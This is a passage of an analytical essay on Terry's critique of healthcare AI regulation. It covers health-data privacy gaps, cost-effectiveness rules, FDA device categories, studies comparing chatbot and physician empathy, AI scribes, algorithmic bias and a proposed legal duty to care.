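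Companies can also infer health information without seeing a medical record. Terry retells the story of the retailer Target, which used changes in shopping habits, such as a switch to unscented lotion, to identify pregnant customers. It sent baby coupons to a teenager whose father did not yet know she was pregnant. In his 2019 article, he adds that AI companies can avoid HIPAA by collecting records without names, although these companies may be the best able to identify the patients.

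Terry also discusses a case from Britain, where the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the hospitals had broken the law, partly because they had not properly told patients. Terry concludes that healthcare providers must do far more to protect patients' privacy and autonomy.

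The data in this case came from a hospital, which HIPAA would cover in the United States. The case therefore falls outside the HIPAA gap, but it shows that patients can lose control of their data inside the regulated system too. It also shows an advantage of a general law, because the British regulator did not first have to decide whether the data counted as healthcare data.

American regulators have since narrowed the gap. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has a rule requiring companies outside HIPAA to notify people of breaches of their health records. It first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug discount service that had shared users' health information with advertisers. In 2024 it amended the rule to clarify that health apps are covered and that disclosing data without the user's permission is a breach.

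Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 goes further. Companies generally need consent to collect or share health data beyond what is necessary for a service the customer requested, and customers can sue over violations. The act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, as in the Target story. The act addresses Terry's complaint that American law mostly governs what companies do with data after collecting them. But it also adds to the patchwork he criticised, because protection now depends on where a person lives as well as who holds the data.

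### Paying for health technology

The third failure is that American regulators seldom ask whether a technology is worth its price. The FDA asks whether a product is safe and works as intended, but doesn't generally require proof that it works better than the alternatives. The FTC checks whether companies have scientific evidence for their claims. For instance, it acted against the makers of Ultimeyes, an app that supposedly improved eyesight. Britain and Germany have public bodies that compare new drugs with existing treatments and use the results to help decide what to cover or how much to pay.

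Terry writes that the closest American equivalent, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, is "fatally hampered" because the Affordable Care Act prohibits it from using QALYs as a metric. The act's wording is narrower than that. It bars the institute from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding what care is cost-effective or recommended, and bars Medicare from using such a threshold for coverage or payment, but it doesn't stop researchers from calculating QALYs. Terry is still right about the practical effect, because an agency that can't act on a figure has little reason to produce it. One objection to QALYs is that they may undervalue the lives of disabled people, which is a question of equity.

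Terry also calls it "somewhat naive" to assume that breaking care into convenient pieces saves money. His best evidence is a 2017 study in *Health Affairs* by Ashwood and colleagues, who used insurance claims from more than 300,000 people in California to examine telephone and video consultations for coughs, colds and similar illnesses. Remote consultations cost about half as much as office visits, but only 12 percent of them replaced a visit to another provider, and the rest were additional. Annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 for each person who used the service.

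The study shows that a cheaper service can raise spending by making care easier to get. It doesn't show that the service was poor value, because claims data don't measure how much the extra consultations helped patients. Some consultations may have prevented a serious complication, while others may only have confirmed a cold. The result also concerns minor illness and may not apply to monitoring chronic disease, where an early warning could prevent a hospital stay.

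Terry argued in 2019 that American healthcare adopts a technology largely according to whether insurers pay for it, and that private insurers often follow Medicare. Since 2025 Medicare has paid clinicians for supplying certain FDA-cleared digital treatments for mental health. In December 2025 it announced ACCESS, a ten-year trial planned to start in July 2026, which pays organisations to manage chronic conditions with the help of technology. They receive the full amount only if enough patients meet health targets, such as lower blood pressure. This brings payment closer to Terry's idea of Value by linking cost to outcomes. However, meeting a target doesn't prove that the technology was responsible or that it was the cheapest way to get the same result.

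### Should consumer products have separate rules?

Terry opposes separate systems of regulation for consumer and professional products. He accepts that some devices, such as anaesthesia machines, are plainly for professionals, but argues that if one label brings lighter rules, unscrupulous companies will describe their products to fit it.

The FDA still relies heavily on such distinctions. Its revised guidance of January 2026 lets makers of some wearable devices report measurements such as blood pressure without agency review, as long as the measurements are for general wellness and not for diagnosing or treating disease. The same sensor would be a medical device if it were sold to manage high blood pressure. In separate guidance issued at the same time, the agency relaxed its approach to some software that recommends a single course of action to a doctor. By law, decision-support software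 can be exempt from device regulation only if it serves health professionals and lets them review the basis for its advice.

There is a reasonable case for regulating software for patients differently from software for doctors. A doctor may notice bad advice that a patient would follow, so software for patients may need stricter rules, which is the opposite of what Terry feared. The wellness exemption is easier to criticise. A person who sees an alarming blood pressure reading may change her medication even if the device is sold as a wellness product, and the company has a strong incentive to describe it that way to avoid review.

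In 2019 Terry went further and proposed that lawmakers abandon, or at least supplement, "device" in federal law and "practice of medicine" in state law, the two concepts that determine whether healthcare regulation applies. "Device" covers everything from a tongue depressor to a surgical robot. Laws on the practice of medicine usually refer to a "person", which makes it unclear whether they apply to software. Terry also advised against extending the rules for nurse practitioners to AI, a comparison he had explored a year earlier, because doing so would carry old categories into a new field.

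Terry uses IBM's Watson to show why the regulatory categories would fail. IBM could argue that Watson only supported doctors and therefore qualified for the decision-support exemption. Terry expects that argument to weaken as the system improves and doctors become less able to check its reasoning. Watson would gradually stop qualifying, with no obvious point at which its legal status changed.

Terry wants to replace the two gateways with one system that covers AI in every industry and sets several requirements instead of giving a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". He adopts a European list that includes human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability, and adds cost-effectiveness and empathy. Regulators could weigh these requirements differently for different products, for example by demanding more safety from one and more transparency from another.

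Utah's agreements partly resemble Terry's universal system. The state sets conditions for each product and plans to measure economic and public health effects as well as safety. But a company needs such an agreement because prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, so who must apply still depends on the old gateway. Terry's system would need a gateway too, because someone would have to define AI. Companies would then have a reason to describe their products as something else.

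## Empathy, individual treatment and equal access

In discussing Empathy, Terry asks whether machines will change what people mean by care, whether they can treat patients as individuals, and whether their benefits will reach people who are poor or sick. He values empathy partly because good care often depends on insight into what a patient needs.

### Machines that comfort

Terry's bleakest example is the "End of Life Care Machine", a proof of concept that its designer posted online. The machine strokes a dying person's arm while a voice apologises that family and friends are absent and says, "You are not alone, you are with me."

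Ellie, a less extreme case, is a virtual interviewer that researchers at the University of Southern California built to assess people for distress, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. They gave it speech and body language that encourage people to talk. Terry asks whether people will accept this "fake" empathy in place of real empathy.

In some conversations, not having a person there may even help. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues told some participants that a computer was running a virtual interviewer and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to reveal things about themselves. Somebody ashamed of a symptom may well prefer a listener who can't judge, but it seems much less likely that a dying person would.

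Terry also considers ordinary care work, which employed at least 3.6 million Americans, mostly at low pay. He cites Noel and Amanda Sharkey, who expect robots that can lift, bathe and feed people to reduce the need for care visits. For many elderly people, a visiting carer is the only human company of the day. But Terry also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that robots mostly do jobs that would otherwise remain undone. A robot is a clear gain for someone who had nobody to help them, but replacing a person's daily visitor with one may leave that person worse off even if the robot does every physical task better.

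Terry thinks "moral deskilling" may matter more than the loss of jobs and technical skills that public debate about robots concentrates on. The term comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that people acquire moral skills through practice, much as they learn a trade. For example, a son who sits with his dying mother learns something about patience and bearing another person's fear. If a machine takes his place, he will be less able to help the next person who needs him. The loss would affect carers as well as patients, and a survey of patient satisfaction would not measure it. However, Terry gives the idea only a sentence and offers no evidence that moral deskilling is happening.

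### Treating patients as individuals

"Robotic" can mean doing the same thing every time, but patients vary a great deal. Terry concedes that human medicine often ignores this too. Doctors tend to prescribe the same drug to everyone with the same diagnosis, although few of those patients will benefit. Matching drugs to patients' genes may help, but Terry asks whether patients will still feel that someone is treating them as individuals when the tailoring comes from data.

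Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained an AI system called Deep Patient on 700,000 patient records and then ran it on new patients' records. Its predictions were consistently strong, even for the onset of puzzling psychiatric disorders, but the researchers could not work out how it made them. Terry quotes a journalist's conclusion that people may eventually have to trust AI's judgement or do without AI.

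The prediction is individual in that it comes from one person's record, but a doctor who passed it on could not tell the patient why she was at risk. Doctors also prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, but they had trials showing that it helped. A system like Deep Patient would need similar evidence that patients do better when doctors act on its predictions.

Newer chatbots can adapt to the patient instead of repeating themselves. In the trial of visit preparation by Tan and colleagues, the structured chatbots were better at fitting the conversation to each patient's health context, and their users more often felt confident about what to ask. But tailoring to medical facts is only part of what Terry wants. He also worries about people who struggle to use the technology at all, and suggests that patients who manage their own data may need something like a navigator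 service.

### Different verdicts on apps and diagnosis

Terry finds the conflict between Automation and Empathy "less clear-cut" for apps than for AI diagnosis. His main evidence against apps is Jordan Etkin's *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), which reports six experiments. Etkin asked people to do something pleasant, such as colouring shapes, walking or reading, and measured how much some of them did, using a pedometer for walking. People whose activity Etkin measured did more of it but enjoyed it less, because paying attention to output made it feel like work.

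Etkin's finding that measuring an activity can make it less enjoyable applies best to fitness trackers. It applies less to blood sugar checks, which people with diabetes don't do for fun. Terry adds that employers and life insurers may press people to wear trackers, which would make exercise feel even more like work.

However, Terry cites surveys suggesting that some consumers already trust certain apps more than their doctors. He compares this with map software, noting that few people now ask a pedestrian for directions when they are lost. He expects the apps' usefulness to weaken objections based on empathy, just as convenience weakened concern about privacy.

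This forecast of behaviour looks sound, given how many people now take health questions to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that they lose nothing by doing so. Unlike a lost driver, who wants only the route, a frightened patient may want a person as well as an answer. Terry thinks the conflict may return as apps rely more on data and act more independently, because programmers will then have to decide which ethical rules to build in.

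Terry calls the tension "far more obvious" in AI diagnosis. He quotes the physician Jerome Groopman, who says doctors start diagnosing a patient when they first meet her, from her complexion, the tilt of her head or the sound of her breathing. Sensors may miss such cues. Terry grants that quick impressions also lead doctors into error, but he thinks the attention behind them reassures patients and encourages them to disclose more. The experiment with virtual interviewers suggests that people sometimes disclose less when they have a human's attention.

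Terry also doubts that diagnosis and treatment are separate stages. A physician might say that she starts treating a patient as soon as they meet. Some American courts separate the two more sharply. They let doctors defend a choice of treatment by showing that a recognised school of medical thought supports it, but they don't allow this defence for a missed diagnosis. If Terry is right, a health system that uses a machine for diagnosis is also handing over part of the treatment to it.

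In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their problem to Google's diagnostic chatbot up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The doctor received the transcript and then saw the patient as usual. The chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases, and patients reported high satisfaction. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the appointments became more or less humane. But every patient still met a doctor, which kept the relationship that Terry wanted to protect.

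### Chatbots that outscore doctors

Terry reports the common view that empathy would be one of the last things to be automated. In 2019, a review commissioned by the British government similarly claimed that empathy and compassion are skills AI cannot replicate.

Researchers have since tested this many times, at least for written responses. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared how chatbots and professionals responded to real patients' questions or complaints. In 13 of them, raters found a chatbot significantly more empathic; the other two were in dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data, the team estimated that ChatGPT had a 73 percent chance of seeming more empathic than a human practitioner, an advantage of about two points on a ten-point scale.

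Most of these raters did not know who had written what. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested how much that matters. They took 65 patients' questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 American adults read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers varied what they told readers about the author, so some of the labels were false:

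| Actual author | Average rating when labelled as a physician's | Average rating when labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Readers gave lower scores to any reply they believed came from a chatbot, but the wording affected scores more than the label did. Even when the replies were correctly labelled, the chatbot's scored higher than the physicians'. This advantage may not hold in a live conversation. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online emotional support in which replies written with AI lost their advantage once users learned that AI was involved.

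Length explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In one of the reviewed studies, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not score significantly higher. CAPC's *A sentiment based comparison of AI and physician generated empathic statements* describes a trial in which 72.4 percent of cancer patients preferred AI-written statements about fear and anxiety to those of palliative care physicians, even though the researchers had standardised the length. The AI's statements were uniformly positive in tone, like those of the end-of-life machine, while the physicians' included negative sentiment. Patients may find a positive tone comforting, but a doctor sometimes has to acknowledge that things are bad.

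Ratings of text have more basic limits as a test of Terry's premise. None of the raters in the 15 studies was the patient who had asked the question, and only one study used a validated empathy scale. Several studies took the human replies from Reddit, where volunteers answer strangers. More importantly, a rater can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but not whether anyone noticed that the patient was frightened, changed the plan because of it or rang the next day.

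Still, Terry's premise was wrong about expressing empathy in writing, which chatbots became very good at while much routine physical care still required people. The premise remains plausible for in-person care, which these studies did not test.

The findings also make moral deskilling easier to imagine. Howcroft and colleagues propose using AI as an "empathic enhancer" that adjusts the tone of messages clinicians have written. A doctor who routinely relied on this would get less practice at expressing empathy. Having the doctor revise an AI draft may be safer, because the doctor at least has to think about what the patient's family needs to hear. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations written for end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Healthcare professionals gave an empathy score of 4 or more to about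 85 percent of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, about 43 percent of the explanations by physicians alone, and about 42 percent of those by AI alone.

### Scribes, human and automated

Doctors may score badly partly because they are busy. Assistants who coded the replies in Ruben's experiment found the physicians' far more hurried than the chatbot's. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* blames a health system that leaves little room for empathy, where doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records.

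Terry mocked hiring scribes to take over the records, finding it absurd that a patient should have to show a rash to "a recent graduate from stenography school". He has a point about privacy, but the joke is a little unfair. According to *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, small studies of human and AI scribes reported that they eased the documentation burden and helped doctors focus on their patients.

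An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to check, so no stranger has to be in the room to take notes. In a randomised trial at UCLA Health in California, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports that scores on a scale of physicians' task load fell by 39.9 points with one product and 31.7 with the other, and that work exhaustion also fell. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes a randomised trial in which a scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5 percent but made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct.

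These results concern doctors, but UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) registers a follow-up to the trial that looks at patients. The follow-up uses surveys in which patients said whether their physician explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The registry entry, last edited in January 2026, contains no results.

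Two non-randomised studies of AI scribes had different results. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers in Asia recorded more eye contact when clinicians used a scribe, though consultations were no shorter. The clinicians chose when to use it, which may have affected the comparison. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a scribe saved 42.7 seconds of documentation time per consultation, but neither patients nor doctors noticed better communication. The scribe's summaries recorded fewer symptoms than the doctors' own notes and often missed non-verbal cues, which Groopman says doctors read from the start. On this evidence, AI scribes make doctors' work easier, but it is unclear whether patients notice a difference.

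### Who gets the benefit

Terry asks whether the new technologies will widen or narrow health gaps between groups. He sees some reason for optimism, because smartphones can present health information in a form that people with little medical knowledge understand. But he observes that expensive wearables and data plans "are not the healthcare tools of the poor or the unhealthy". The companies that own the data may also have little interest in such people, except to exclude them.

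Recent studies support both expectations. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, describe a study in which GPT-4 simplified pathology reports and raised patients' comprehension scores from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10. They also found that AI replies were sometimes harder to read for patients with low literacy. A model can write simply if someone asks it to, but the people who most need simple language may be the least likely to know they can ask.

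The research itself excludes some patients. To join the Boston study, patients needed English as their primary language, an account on the clinic's online portal and a device other than a mobile phone. The UCLA follow-up covers only visits in English, because of limits in the scribe products. These restrictions are understandable in early trials, but they mean the good results come from patients who already find the system easier to use.

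Terry also warned that algorithms could pick up bias from their data without anyone intending it. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra help, and it ranked them by predicted cost. Because those health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

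Even fair software would affect only part of the problem. Terry cites an estimate that clinical care accounts for 20 percent of what determines health, behaviour for 30 percent and social conditions for 50 percent. He mentions Bill Gates's suggestion of taxing robots to fund worker retraining, and asks, without answering, whether some redistribution is necessary to guarantee equal access to the most advanced care.

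### A duty to care

Terry's article lists empathy among the requirements for healthcare AI but leaves open how to turn it into law. One proposal comes from *The Duty to Care*, an article by Tamar Tavory and a co-author, forthcoming in the *Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law, and Ethics* and described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop*. The two lawyers argue that existing rules treat patients as independent holders of rights to notice, privacy, transparency and a remedy if something goes wrong, although real patients are often anxious or confused and depend on others. Software that reassures patients, explains their discharge instructions or influences whether they seek help takes part in a relationship of care, so the lawyers want the law to regulate it as part of that relationship.

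They therefore don't think it is enough to require a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what the AI does, because a physician might supervise the system properly or might only make it look respectable. They would ask whether a worried patient can reliably reach a person, who is responsible for advice that is too reassuring, and whether the system shifts emotional work from clinicians to families. They apply the same test to informed consent. AI could explain a treatment in a patient's own language and answer questions over several days, but a hospital could also use it mainly to document that responsibility had passed to the patient.

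The law professor Nicholson Price also thinks regulators rely too much on a human in the loop. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he wants policymakers to give individual clinicians a smaller role in overseeing AI. The two positions are compatible because clinicians could stop checking every recommendation and still be available to patients, which is closer to what Terry means by Empathy.

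It is hard to decide when someone has breached a duty to care. A court could establish whether an app offered a working route to a nurse, but it would struggle to decide whether the app had deepened a patient's vulnerability, another question the two lawyers want asked. The Boston study shows how demanding a strict version of the duty could be. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to step in if the patient became distressed or the chatbot risked causing harm, and talked to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. No conversation met the criteria for being stopped, but a clinic that supervised every chat this way would save little of its doctors' time.
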